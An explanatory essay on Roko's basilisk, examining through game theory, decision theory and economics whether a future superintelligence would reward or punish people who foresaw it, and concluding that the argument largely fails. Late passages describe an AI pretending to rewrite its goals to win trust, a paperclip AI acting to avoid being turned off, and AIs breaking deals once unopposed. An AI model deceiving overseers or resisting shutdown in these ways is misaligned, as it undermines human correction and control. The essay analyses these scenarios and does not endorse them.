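# Why a future superintelligence might reward or punish people who foresaw it, and where the argument fails

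## What makes a threat or a promise credible

A superintelligence is a possible future AI that is far more capable than any human and pursues its goals effectively. Some writers argue that such an AI would have reason to reward people who helped bring it about, or to penalise people who foresaw it and did not help, because people who expect this would act differently now. The best-known version of the argument is Roko's basilisk, from 2010. The argument draws mostly on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and decision theory, the study of what it is rational for an agent to do.

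Suppose a woman gives $1,000 today to a project that aims to build a superintelligence, hoping that the AI will later find out who paid for it and repay them many times over. An article on LessWrong, the community blog where Roko made his argument, describes a similar arrangement between Alice, who leaves a large sum of money, and Bob, who will receive it but does not exist yet. The woman has to pay first, and she cannot discuss terms with the AI. By the time the AI can repay her, her gift has already had its effect, and repayment cannot make the gift any larger. Does she have good reason to expect the money back?

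The woman is an anticipator, a person who thinks about the AI before it exists and predicts what it will do. Follow-through means that the AI gives her the reward or penalty she expected.

### Reasons, threats and offers

People keep their word for different reasons. One shopkeeper honours refunds because she thinks it wrong to break a promise, and she would do so even if she could break one without anyone finding out. Keeping her word has final value for her, meaning that she values it for itself. Another honours refunds because satisfied customers return. Keeping his word has only instrumental value for him, as a means to repeat business, and he would stop if it no longer brought customers back.

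*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on whether humans could strike a deal with a young AI, argues that a superintelligence would probably have neither an intrinsic nor an instrumental reason to honour the deal. Keeping promises benefits people who deal with one another repeatedly, and the essay argues that humans evolved a plain distaste for cheating because it was easier to evolve than a talent for working out when cheating is safe. It concludes that we shouldn't expect training to give an AI the same distaste. This is a conjecture about systems nobody has built yet, and a reader could reasonably be less confident in it. But the argument about rewards and punishments relies on instrumental reasons. It holds that an AI with quite different goals would follow through because doing so serves those goals, even if it had no sense of honour or taste for revenge.

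A threat makes its target worse off for not complying than if the other party had left them alone. An offer makes the target better off for complying, and a promise is the undertaking to deliver what one has offered. Whether a proposal counts as a threat or an offer therefore depends on the point of comparison, and philosophers disagree about which to use. *Coercive Wage Offers* reports the test that Robert Nozick proposed in 1969, which compares the consequences with those in the "normal and expected course of events". *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on ethics, gives Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they were, yet is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt prefers to compare the consequences with what would happen if the proposer were absent. His test suits a future AI better, since there is no normal and expected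 way for a superintelligence to treat people who lived before it. Under his test, an AI that repays donors and ignores everyone else has made an offer, because the people it ignores are no worse off than if it had never existed, even if they regret not giving.

A threat or promise is credible when its target has good reason to expect the other party to carry it out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) distinguishes threats from warnings. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, which is easy to believe because he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would prefer not to shoot if the moment came. In these terms, an AI that enjoyed punishing people for its own sake would be issuing a warning, while one that punished only to get something out of it would be making a threat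 and would have to give people some reason to believe it would follow through.

### A game solved backwards

That difficulty shows up in a game with two moves. The first player complies with a demand or refuses. If she refuses, the second player lets the matter drop or punishes her and takes a loss himself. The payoffs for the threat below follow a game of Schelling's, with his two unspecified losses both set at 4. In the promise, which uses illustrative numbers, the first player decides whether to give, and the second then decides whether to repay.

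| Game | What happens | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | She complies | 0 | 1 |
| Threat | She refuses, he lets it drop | 1 | 0 |
| Threat | She refuses, he punishes | −4 | −4 |
| Promise | She gives nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Promise | She gives, he repays | 1 | 1 |
| Promise | She gives, he does not repay | −1 | 3 |

Solving such a game backwards means working out what the player with the last decision would do, and then what the earlier player should do given that. In the threat game, the last decision comes after the first player refuses. The second player gets 0 if he does nothing and −4 if he punishes her, so he does nothing. The first player can predict this, so she is choosing between 0 for complying and 1 for refusing, and she refuses. However forcefully he threatened beforehand to punish her, the threat didn't change the payoffs, so it gives her no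 reason to comply.

If the second player could bind himself beforehand to punish a refusal, the first player would be choosing between 0 and −4, and she would comply. He would get 1 without having to punish her. Someone who makes a threat therefore never wants to carry it out, but does want to be unable to avoid carrying it out if the other party refuses. Schelling lists ways to arrange this. A driver can go too fast to stop. A negotiator can hand the decision to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat, or can stake a reputation on it. Each method changes what the threatener would want to do, or could do, after a refusal, and each must be in place and visible before the other party moves.

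The promise fails in the same way. Once the first player has given, the second keeps 3, because repaying would leave him with 1. She foresees this and gives nothing, so both finish with 0 when both could have had 1. Both players would therefore want a way to bind him to repay. Schelling cites the "right" to be sued as a legal privilege of corporations. A firm that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow, because lenders couldn't force it to repay.

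The other party must also be able to tell that whoever made the threat or promise is bound by it. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* gives the example of a used car that is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it is broken. The salesman asks $8,000, so the buyer should pay only if she is more than 80 per cent sure that the car works. If she is less sure than that because she cannot tell honest salesmen from dishonest ones, even an honest salesman loses the sale.

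Unlike a salesman, the superintelligence in the opening case cannot sign a contract or hire an agent before the woman decides, because it does not exist yet. She has only her own prediction of what kind of decision-maker it will be. The argument requires that this prediction give the AI a reason to repay her, and whether it can do so depends on how a rational agent ought to choose.

### Newcomb's problem and the exact copy

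The usual standard of rational choice is expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. To find the expected utility of an act, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability if one does that act, and adds up the results:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, if one does the act) × U(outcome)

A rational agent picks the act with the highest total. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts the formula. They disagree about the word "if".

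Newcomb's problem, which Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, illustrates the disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) state it with the usual sums in *Functional Decision Theory*. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before leaving, a predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time put the million in the opaque box if, and only if, she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

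Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best effects, taking the past as fixed. Whether the million is in the box is already settled. Let p be the probability that it is there. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So the causal decision theorist takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the million out, so the theorist usually gets $1,000.

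Yudkowsky and Soares read the "if" differently. They think the agent should treat the prediction as varying with the choice, since a good predictor has in effect already worked through the agent's reasoning. Taking one box then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 plus the sure $1,000, or $11,000. By this calculation, one box is the better choice as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, whichever way the agent chooses.

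Defenders of causal decision theory usually answer that the problem simply rewards irrational people. One can imagine a predictor who enriches anyone who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would adopt that rule as a result. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what she expects the agent to do, not to how the agent reasons, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. This answers the alphabet comparison, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks that, with the boxes already filled, the agent's choice makes no difference to what the predictor expected. The dispute is still open. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, reject the principle behind the usual case for taking both boxes, then offer a new argument for doing so.

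The prisoner's dilemma sets up the same conflict between two agents. Each must cooperate or defect without knowing what the other does. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, both get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting brings an extra $1,000 whatever the other player does, which seems a decisive reason to defect against a stranger whose choice has nothing to do with one's own.

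If the other player is an exact copy in a separate room, a causal decision theorist still defects, because nothing he does can affect the copy's choice. The copy defects too, and each leaves with $1,000. But because they reason in the same way, they will choose alike, so the only possible results are $1 million each or $1,000 each. An agent who gives weight to this cooperates. The sums match those in Newcomb's problem because the two problems have the same structure, as David Lewis showed in 1979. The copy's cooperation corresponds to the full box.

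Several theories recommend cooperating with the copy. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory, Wei Dai developed updateless decision theory from it, and functional decision theory came later. The Alignment Forum's *Newcomb's Problem* states their shared principle as "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." Besides what the agent's choice causes, these theories count what others did because they predicted it. They are policy-based decision theories, where a policy is a rule that fixes in advance what an agent does in each situation. If a fixed procedure yields "cooperate", it is logically impossible for it to yield "defect", yet under these theories the agent has to consider what would happen if it did. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning.

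### Influence without a cause

Influence of this kind is acausal because it works through one agent's prediction of another, not through any physical effect of the later act. Two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, will both show 7336 when adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who reads one display can be confident about the other, although no signal has passed between them. A prediction and the act it predicts can agree in much the same way, because the predictor worked out beforehand what the agent's reasoning would yield. A coincidental match does not provide this kind of influence. If both calculators happen to be pink, choosing a green one in Paris would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo.

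The word "influence" is therefore slightly misleading. When the AI decides about the woman's $1,000, it cannot change what she did. Any influence came from her expectation, which she formed years earlier from the evidence she had then. If she would have expected repayment no matter what the AI was going to do, its actual choice did not influence her, either causally or acausally.

The two approaches give different results for Alice and Bob. According to LessWrong, a Bob who follows causal decision theory would not spend resources on rewarding or punishing a single decision that Alice has already made. If Alice knows how he reasons, she will not leave him money in the hope of a return. A Bob who follows a policy-based theory can see that Alice has an accurate model of him, so what he does will match what she expected. He may then have a reason to pay, like the traveller in the problem called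 Parfit's hitchhiker, whom a driver rescues from the desert only if she foresees that he will pay her afterwards. Both results assume that Alice knows how Bob decides; in the LessWrong article, she knows his source code exactly.

### What it costs to keep a threat or a promise

Schelling observes that someone who makes a promise takes a loss when it succeeds, while someone who makes a threat takes a loss when it fails. In the games above, the second player loses 4 by punishing a refusal and 2 by repaying a gift. Suppose he faces a thousand first players and keeps his word every time. If they all comply, he loses nothing on his threats and 2,000 on his promises. If 900 comply, he loses 400 on the threats and 1,800 on the promises. If nobody complies, he loses 4,000 on the threats and nothing on the promises.

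Size also matters differently for promises and threats. Someone who promises more than he needed to, and succeeds, has to give up the excess, while someone who threatens more than he needed to loses nothing if the other side gives way, because he never has to carry out the threat. This alone would favour enormous threats, but Schelling points out that threats sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to their size. The target may never have heard the threat, may be unable to comply, or may want different things from what the threatener supposed.

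He calculates what a threat is worth to the threatener when it might fail. Let P be the chance that a target refuses despite a threat large enough to deter an ordinary target, π the probability that the threatener punishes a refusal, and Y what punishing costs him. The threat is then worth 1 − P − PπY to him. If P is one in ten and Y is 4, a threat of certain punishment is worth 0.5, while a threat to punish with a probability of one in four is worth 0.8. The second threat still deters, because with these payoffs an ordinary target is better off complying whenever the probability of punishment is above one in five. With Y still at 4, if more than one target in five would refuse despite the threat, threatening certain punishment is worth less to him than making no threat.

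A player thus loses nothing by making a threat only in the limiting case where everyone hears it, understands it and is able to obey. Even then, that does not make the threat credible, because the first player wants to know what the second would do if she refused. Once she has refused, punishing her would still lower his payoff by 4 and gain him nothing he could not have had by letting the matter drop.

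## The argument, premise by premise

In July 2010 Roko, a regular contributor to LessWrong, described an AI that might punish people for something they had already refused to do, because of what they had foreseen about it. His post, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden", dealt with existential risks, dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Some of his readers gave money to the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hoped to ensure that the first superintelligence would be benevolent. Roko worried about how that benevolent AI might treat these donors.

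### What Roko wrote

Roko wrote that if all went well, the AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and did not give their entire disposable income to reducing them. People who feared this would give more, making a good outcome more likely. This AI would follow coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for a hypothetical procedure that pursues human goals while leaving room for moral progress. It would want to exist as early as possible because, according to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a website critical of LessWrong, more than 150,000 people die every day whom a benevolent superintelligence could have saved. Roko granted that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall,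 so enough lives saved could outweigh the harm to some donors.

On this account, the AI would not penalise people who had ignored existential risks, but would penalise people who gave something and could have given more. This makes more sense as an incentive than as justice, because only people who think about the AI can respond to what they expect it to do. For the same reason, Roko thought the AI would take a particular interest in people who had considered his argument, since they had the best chance of working out how it would reason. His remedy, the "Quantum Billionaire Trick" of the post's full title, was to buy a lottery ticket and resolve to donate any winnings. He assumed that every possible result of the draw happens in some branch of the universe, so some version of the buyer would win and donate the money.

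The word "precommitted" is a problem, because an AI that binds itself decades after the donors have decided is too late to influence them. Roko's claim must therefore be that some people can work out in advance that the AI would be the sort of agent that follows through.

Roko meant all this as an objection to building such an AI. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post, recounts an exchange from the original discussion. A commenter named Gerard said that threats of this kind would bring an angry mob to the institute's gates, not more money. Roko agreed, saying he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted the institute to replace coherent extrapolated volition with a goal that would not let an AI penalize people trying to reduce existential risk.

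Roko's central claim was that if people build this kind of AI, it will punish some of those who foresaw it. Someone who accepts this claim could conclude that they had better help build it, or equally, as Roko did, that nobody should build it.

### The ban and the misreading

Yudkowsky, who had founded LessWrong, replied angrily, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the subject from the site for several years. One reason he gave was Roko's report that the idea was causing someone at the institute serious distress. In a later explanation quoted on LessWrong, he said it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right about a benevolent AI, but he was afraid somebody might find a variant that did work. He regarded the post as a potential information hazard, information that can harm people who learn it, and saw no benefit in spreading it. He also doubted that anyone knew enough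 about a future AI to give it a motive to follow through, and thought people should ignore threats of this kind anyway. According to the RationalWiki article, he later called the deletion "a huge mistake".

The ban drew attention to the post and kept people who had rejected its argument from explaining why. Within months, an anonymous editor of an online article about LessWrong had inferred from Yudkowsky's comments that the site's users believed the argument. In 2014 David Auerbach described them in *Slate* as "freaked out" by it. LessWrong maintains that its users broadly rejected the argument, that the basilisk was never dangerous, and that people who claim otherwise have cited no evidence except the ban. LessWrong has an interest in this account, but RationalWiki, which does not, agrees that neither the site nor Yudkowsky advocated the basilisk as true. It adds that some users took the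 idea seriously, and that a few found it distressing even though they were fairly sure it was silly.

RationalWiki also presents the argument as a reason to give money to AI projects, which reverses Roko's conclusion. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* objects that people who repeat this version never cite a case of anyone using the argument to raise funds.

### Alice and Bob

LessWrong's story of Alice and Bob simplifies the idea to two agents. Bob is a program, programmed to do something Alice likes if she left him money and something she dislikes if she did not.

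Alice has read the code, so she knows how Bob will treat her whether she leaves the money or keeps it, and she is certain that he will exist one day. Suppose leaving the money costs her 10, Bob's reward is worth 15 to her, and his penalty is worth −15. She ends up with 5 if she leaves the money and −15 if she keeps it, so she leaves it. She has only read a program and worked out what it does, and nobody has threatened her or offered her anything.

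By the time Bob runs, the money is either there or it isn't, so only a policy-based theory gives him a reason to follow through. Alice can't have correctly expected him to follow through if he doesn't, so under such a theory he treats his decision as determining both what she read in his code and what happens to her now.

Half of Bob's program is an offer, though LessWrong describes the program as seeming blackmail. If Alice were sure Bob would exist, either the reward or the penalty alone would be enough to make her leave the money, since each is worth 15 to her and she gives up only 10. With both, she should leave the money if she thinks the chance that Bob will exist is better than one in three, but with only one of them, the chance has to be better than two in three.

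The story is also simpler than the case Roko was worried about, in which people have no code to read and can only guess about an AI that nobody has designed. Alice's money does not affect whether Bob exists. She is certain that he will, so she can only decide how to deal with him. Roko's donors, however, were helping to bring about the agent they feared, and it could not punish anyone if nobody built it. They could therefore follow his conclusion that people should build something else, an option Alice did not have.

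### The general argument

Roko's version contains several details that the underlying argument does not need. The agent need not be benevolent, because an AI that cared only about making paperclips might also want to have started sooner. The argument also does not depend on punishment. As explained on LessWrong, an agent that can commit to keeping a promise after it has stopped being worthwhile can also commit to carrying out a threat against its own interests. In a LessWrong discussion titled *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, one commenter mentions having met two people, neither influenced by Roko, who hoped that a future AI would reward them for projects that made its creation more likely. This is only an anecdote, but the hope is natural, and the woman who gave $1,000 had the same one.

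In a form that covers rewards and punishments alike, the argument has five premises:

1. Some people foresee the agent, and what they do depends on how they expect it to treat them.
2. The agent values the result of what they do.
3. Their expectation tracks what the agent would really do.
4. The agent lets this count when it decides whether to follow through, although by then following through brings only cost.
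5. What the agent gains from their expectation exceeds the cost of following through.

If all five premises are true, the agent has a reason to follow through on rewards and punishments, because doing so serves its other goals, whatever they are. It therefore also has a reason to be the kind of agent that people rightly expect to follow through. The argument does not require it to feel gratitude towards the people who helped it or resentment towards those who did not.

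The argument needs anticipators whose expectations change what they do. The two people in the anecdote suggest that this sometimes happens, at least with rewards. The change must also suit the agent, and Gerard's remark about the mob shows how a threat could have the opposite effect. The anticipators must also believe that the agent can reward or punish them. RationalWiki describes a version in which the agent does this to people who have since died by creating simulations of them. As the article says, someone who does not regard a simulation as herself has no reason to act differently because of it, and the agent then gains nothing by treating the simulation well or badly. The objection does not apply to people who are still alive when the agent arrives.

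The agent must also care about what the anticipators did. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe a two-stage game between a person and an artificial general intelligence (AGI). The AGI has promised to reward the person for being nice or threatened to punish her for being mean. She chooses which to be, and the AGI then decides whether to keep its word. Neither the promise nor the threat is credible, as in Schelling's threat game and the promise game beside it. Miller and colleagues treat the two cases alike, and they expect AGIs with many different final goals to want a way of making their word believable. But they think an AI that quickly became the most powerful being in the universe would probably not bother to change itself to win other agents' trust. They also stipulate that the AGI is better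 off if the person is nice. Roko's argument is about people who acted before the agent existed, so it needs some account of why their conduct matters to the agent.

Miller and colleagues suggest that the AGI in the game could solve this problem by rewriting its utility function, the description of its goals, so that breaking its word would greatly reduce its utility. The person would have to be able to at least partly observe the change before she chose. Anticipators have to predict the change instead of observing it, and their predictions must depend on what the agent would really do. Miller and colleagues also note that an AGI would do even better if it could make others believe it had rewritten its goals without doing so, so they expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake.

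Once the agent exists, changing its goals would not affect choices people have already made. Miller and colleagues argue that a rational AGI changes its utility function only if it expects this to serve the goals it already has. If those goals give weight only to future effects, becoming an agent that rewards past donors would use up resources and achieve nothing. An agent that doesn't already value keeping its word therefore needs another reason to follow through. In the argument, that reason comes from policy-based decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes how an agent that follows functional decision theory and faces an accurate predictor treats its own way of deciding as if it were a public commitment, without having to bind itself or spend resources on a way to do so. The less the predictor can foresee, the weaker this commitment becomes.

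The RationalWiki article compares the basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should live as if God exists because the possible reward far exceeds anything one gives up. Unlike the wager, the five premises are about what the agent would have reason to do, and they leave open how an anticipator should respond. A large enough imagined reward or penalty might tempt someone to act even if the chance of receiving it were tiny, but its size gives the agent no reason to deliver it.

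### The follow-through condition

The agent's gain and cost can be set out in a simple model. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured any of these quantities. The agent has an instrumental reason to follow through only if

t × e × V > k × c

| Symbol | Meaning | Base value |
|---|---|---|
| t | Tracking: how much more strongly anticipators expect follow-through from an agent that would do it than from one that would not | 0.5 |
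| e | Days by which full expectation would hasten the agent's arrival | 2 |
| V | Value to the agent of arriving one day sooner | 1,000 |
| k | Number of people to whom it owes a reward or a punishment | 50 |
| c | Cost to the agent of treating each of them as they expected | 2 |

With these values, the left side is 0.5 × 2 × 1,000 = 1,000 and the right side is 50 × 2 = 100, so following through is worthwhile.

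A comparison of two agents shows where the formula comes from. In this example, anticipators put the chance of follow-through at 80 per cent for an agent that would do it and at 30 per cent for one that would not. The difference, 0.5, is the value of t. If anticipators fully expected follow-through, the agent would arrive two days sooner, and the model assumes that partial expectation brings it forward in proportion. The agent that follows through therefore arrives 1.6 days sooner than if nobody had expected it to. That is worth 1,600 to the agent, and subtracting the 100 it gives up by following through leaves 1,500. The other agent arrives 0.6 days sooner, gains 600 and gives up nothing. Following through leaves the first agent 900 better off than the second, which is the difference between the two sides of the formula.

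Now suppose that anticipators would put the chance at 30 per cent whichever kind of agent was coming. Both agents then arrive 0.6 days sooner and gain 600, but the one that follows through loses 100 by doing so and is left with 500. Tracking is zero, so following through only makes the agent worse off. The agent benefited from what people expected, but it would have benefited just as much if it had been the kind that never follows through. Making each day worth a million would not change this, because both agents would gain the same amount.

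If V is zero, accurate prediction does not give the agent a reason to follow through either. People may work harder because they foresee its actions, but the agent gains nothing from arriving sooner and is still 100 worse off for following through.

When neither t nor V is zero, whether follow-through is worthwhile depends on how large the values are. At the other base values, tracking has to be above 0.05. If a day were worth a million to the agent, tracking above 0.00005 would be enough. This explains much of the appeal of Roko's version, in which more people die with every day of delay. But the same concern for people would also raise c, because a benevolent agent would count the harm to those it punished as a reason against punishing them, so it remains an open question whether it would punish anyone.

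The same formula applies to rewards and punishments, with k as the number of people rewarded or punished. Suppose 50 of 500 anticipators help. Rewarding them would take 100 units of resources, and punishing the other 450 would take 900. If either policy alone would hasten the agent's arrival by two days, a benefit worth 1,000 units, then either would be worthwhile, though punishment would leave a net gain of only 100. Doing both would use 1,000 units, so the agent would gain nothing overall unless the combination hastened its arrival by more than two days.

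The effect can also be negative. If the prospect of punishment turned people against the project, as Gerard predicted, and full expectation of it delayed the agent by one day, e would be −1. With everything else at its base value, the left side would be −500, and an agent that followed through would be 600 worse off than one that did not. Rewards seem less likely to provoke such opposition, so for the same people e might well be positive for an offer and negative for a threat.

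The formula assumes the fourth premise, that the agent gives weight to the left side. An agent that follows causal decision theory gives it none, because by the time it decides, it has already gained or lost the extra days. At the base values, it therefore compares a loss of 100 with a gain of zero.

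## Why following through looks pointless once the agent exists

By the time a superintelligence can repay the woman for her $1,000, the project has long since spent the money, and repaying her does nothing more for the project. Penalising someone who foresaw the AI and gave nothing is also pointless, because it cannot bring in the money that person kept years ago. Either way, the agent gives up resources it could have used for its own goals. This is the most straightforward objection to the fourth premise, that the agent takes the effect of people's expectations into account when it decides whether to follow through.

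Tillotson made part of the same point in *A Sermon Preached before the Queen at Whitehall* (1690). He said that the main purpose of a divine threat is to prevent the punishment it mentions. Someone who makes a promise gives the other person a right to what he promised, and wrongs her if he breaks it, but someone who makes a threat keeps the right to punish and need use it only as far as good government requires. When God spared Nineveh after announcing its destruction, the prophet Jonah was angry, but the people of the city had nothing to complain of. Tillotson also saw that a threat has "quite lost its force" once people believe that nobody will carry it out, so he urged his listeners to expect the worst anyway.

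By his reasoning, the woman would have a claim on the AI if it had promised to repay her, but it never promised her anything.

### Time inconsistency

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best beforehand but no longer best once people have acted on it. Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that this can happen even to a government that wants only what is good for its citizens. One of their examples is patents. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an inventor can develop a drug at a cost of 10. With a patent, she earns 15 in sales and the public gains 20. Without one, competitors copy the drug and the price falls, so she earns nothing and the public gains 40.

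| What happens | Inventor gets | Public gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does not develop the drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She develops it and keeps the patent | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| She develops it and loses the patent | −10 | 40 | 30 |

Before the drug exists, the government's best choice is to promise a patent. Once the drug exists, withdrawing the patent raises the total from 25 to 30. If the government always picks whatever is best at the time, it will withdraw the patent. The inventor can foresee this, so she never develops the drug, and the total is 0.

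Kydland and Prescott also give an example that works more like a penalty. A government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. If people were sure it would never put up flood defences, they would not build there. But once the houses are there, protecting them is worth the cost. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for the defences.

In both cases the government considers the future carefully and still does badly. Kydland and Prescott work out what it leaves out, using a model with two periods. In the first period, people act partly on the policy they expect in the second. When the second period comes, the government treats what they did as fixed. A plan made at the start would also have counted this product:

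effect of the later policy on what people did earlier × value of that change

The policy that looks best at the time is also the best plan only if one of the two factors is zero. Their product is closely related to the left side of the follow-through condition, where tracking times effect gives the first factor and the value to the agent gives the second. It is enough for people to partly foresee the policy.

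Kydland and Prescott find it hard to blame a policymaker who ignores how people's expectations of her affected their earlier decisions, since she has no incentive to consider that effect. A superintelligence that takes the past as fixed would ignore it too.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) describes several ways governments can deal with the problem. They can earn a reputation by keeping inflation down, pass laws that delay policy changes, or hand monetary policy to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew on this research when they reformed their central banks. But a government exists while people are deciding and will have to deal with other inventors and savers later, whereas a superintelligence does not exist when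 the woman decides and may not need anyone's trust afterwards.

### Reputation and the chain store

A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If he stays out, he gets 1 and the store gets 5. If he opens and the store shares the market with him, each gets 2. If the store starts a price war, both get 0.

If everyone reasons backwards from the last town, the store never fights. In the last town there is nobody left to scare off, so the store shares. The competitor in the nineteenth town can work this out. A price war against him would not change what happens in the last town, so he expects the store to share with him as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 20 competitors open and the store makes 40. Yet it seems obvious that the store should fight the first few competitors to scare off the others.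 If it fought two, kept out the next 15 and shared with the last three, it would make 81. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, called this clash between game theory and plausible behaviour disturbing. He thought that explaining how people really behave would take a theory of limited rationality.

In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that rational players could also behave in the plausible way. They supposed that competitors think there is a small chance that the store prefers a price war. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight early on, because sharing even once would show that it is ordinary. In Kreps and Wilson's model, with the payoffs above, a competitor stays out if the chance that the store prefers price wars is greater than (1/2)ⁿ, where n is the number of towns left, including his own. If that chance is one in a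 hundred, the first 14 competitors stay out, and an ordinary store can expect to make 82 in all. When only six towns are left, that chance is too small to keep the next competitor out.

The first competitor has never seen the store fight anyone, but he stays out because he knows it would fight him to impress the others. So the AI's lack of a track record does not rule out reputation as a reason for it to follow through. An anticipator could reason like the first competitor if she had grounds to think the AI would still have somebody to impress after it arrived.

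Rival AIs, or people whose help the AI still needed, might be watching. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI that had become the most powerful agent in the solar system might expect to one day meet its equals from elsewhere in the universe, who could learn something about its goals from how it had treated life on Earth.

Such onlookers seem to have little reason to care about the woman's $1,000. They would want to know whether the AI keeps its agreements, and it never made one with her. Penalising people who had not helped to create it could even make them wary of the AI, since they had not helped either. Miller and colleagues also point out that an AI able to rewrite its own goals would lose less by ruining its reputation, because it could win back trust by visibly changing those goals. Others would therefore put less weight on its record.

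### The last round

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, which Yudkowsky and Soares wrote as an online supplement to a book, argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep a deal with humans, because they could no longer punish it for breaking its word. The supplement explains this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player can do well by cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move, a strategy called tit for tat. But if both know there are exactly ten rounds, each does better by defecting in the tenth, when the other can no longer retaliate. Game theorists usually avoid this problem by making the number of rounds random, since people in real life seldom know they will never meet again.

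Sometimes players do know, or are nearly certain, that they are in the last round. The essay gives the example of the European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans and took back the land once the tribes were too weak to resist. It describes those powers as being in the last round from their own point of view. A superintelligence without rivals would be in the same position towards everyone who lived before it, and its position would be more secure.

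The essay acknowledges that the historical evidence is mixed. Some European factions mostly kept their treaties, and many rulers generously rewarded foreigners who had supported them. It attributes much of this to the human sense of honour, which a superintelligence might lack. But the last-round reasoning also assumes that the agent is sure the game is over, and repaying a few donors might take almost none of its resources. In the example used for the follow-through condition, treating 50 people as they expected used 100 units. If a future onlooker's trust were worth 10,000 units and depended on that treatment, even a 2 per cent chance of meeting such an onlooker would justify it. The weak point is the assumption that an onlooker's trust would depend on it.

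### What a superintelligence might still want from people

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) is more hopeful about how a superintelligence would treat people in general. He assumes that it gives no weight to human welfare, would rather take things than pay for them, and wants something people produce, such as zinc. If governments can punish it effectively, it trades. If it is too strong for that but people can move to a rival AI's territory, it takes less so that they will stay. Even an AI with no rivals has a reason not to take everything, because people who lose everything will produce less afterwards.

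Suppose an AI with no rivals could seize everything, which would bring it 10 this year and 2 in every later year, or take a share worth 6 every year. Thompson's condition for taking the share is

δ × (10 − 2) ≥ 10 − 6

where δ is the value the AI now puts on a unit it will receive next year. It therefore takes the share if next year's unit is worth at least half as much to it as this year's. Thompson expects a digital mind that can keep backup copies of itself to be much more patient than that.

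An AI like this is not in the last round as long as people's output still matters to it, since they can respond by producing less. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, the idea that even someone who is better at everything gains by concentrating on what she does best and leaving other work to others. An AI might likewise leave zinc mining to people because it has better uses for its computing power. This is reasonable as long as getting zinc from people takes few resources, but a superintelligence might be able to build machines that mine it using less land and energy than people need to live. However long the AI's restraint lasts, it depends on what people will produce next, so it doesn't help someone whose contribution is already in the past.

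Thompson's last model looks closer to the woman's case, because one side pays before the other delivers. People know the AI has only one chance to take what they have, so they produce just enough to live on and offer to produce more if it pays them in advance. Suppose the zinc they would deliver is worth 5 to the AI on delivery, and turning its attention elsewhere is worth 4. The AI will pay in advance if waiting for delivery reduces the zinc's value by no more than a fifth. Once paid, people keep their side of the bargain, because otherwise the AI would take what little they have.

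But in this model the AI pays first and people then owe it zinc, whereas the woman paid first and hopes the AI will think it owes her something. People in the model who produce a surplus before the AI has paid lose all of it, because taking is always worth more to the AI than trading. They avoid that mistake, but the woman made it, and the mechanism does not cover debts from before the agent existed.

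She might be repaid indirectly. Thompson suggests that a powerful AI might limit its own freedom, for instance by fixing its tax rates, so that people would produce more. Some new governments have taken over the debts of the governments they replaced because they wanted to borrow again. An AI that wanted human investment might likewise repay its earliest backers. It would do so to attract new investors, though, and could stop when it no longer needed them.

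### Changing goals in time

Binding differs from reputation because someone who has bound himself keeps his word even when nobody is watching. Miller and colleagues propose that an AI could bind itself by rewriting its goals. Their example is a fictional AI that cares only about making paperclips. When it reaches roughly human intelligence, its programmers grow worried and think about turning it off. The AI changes its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. Later it gives a third of the weight to humanity as a whole. By the time it is powerful enough to do as it likes with people, it no longer wants to harm them.

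The AI first considers pretending to change, but it judges that the programmers are too likely to catch it. They can still turn it off, so it has a reason to change. The woman has no such power over the AI, because it was started only after she had given her money.

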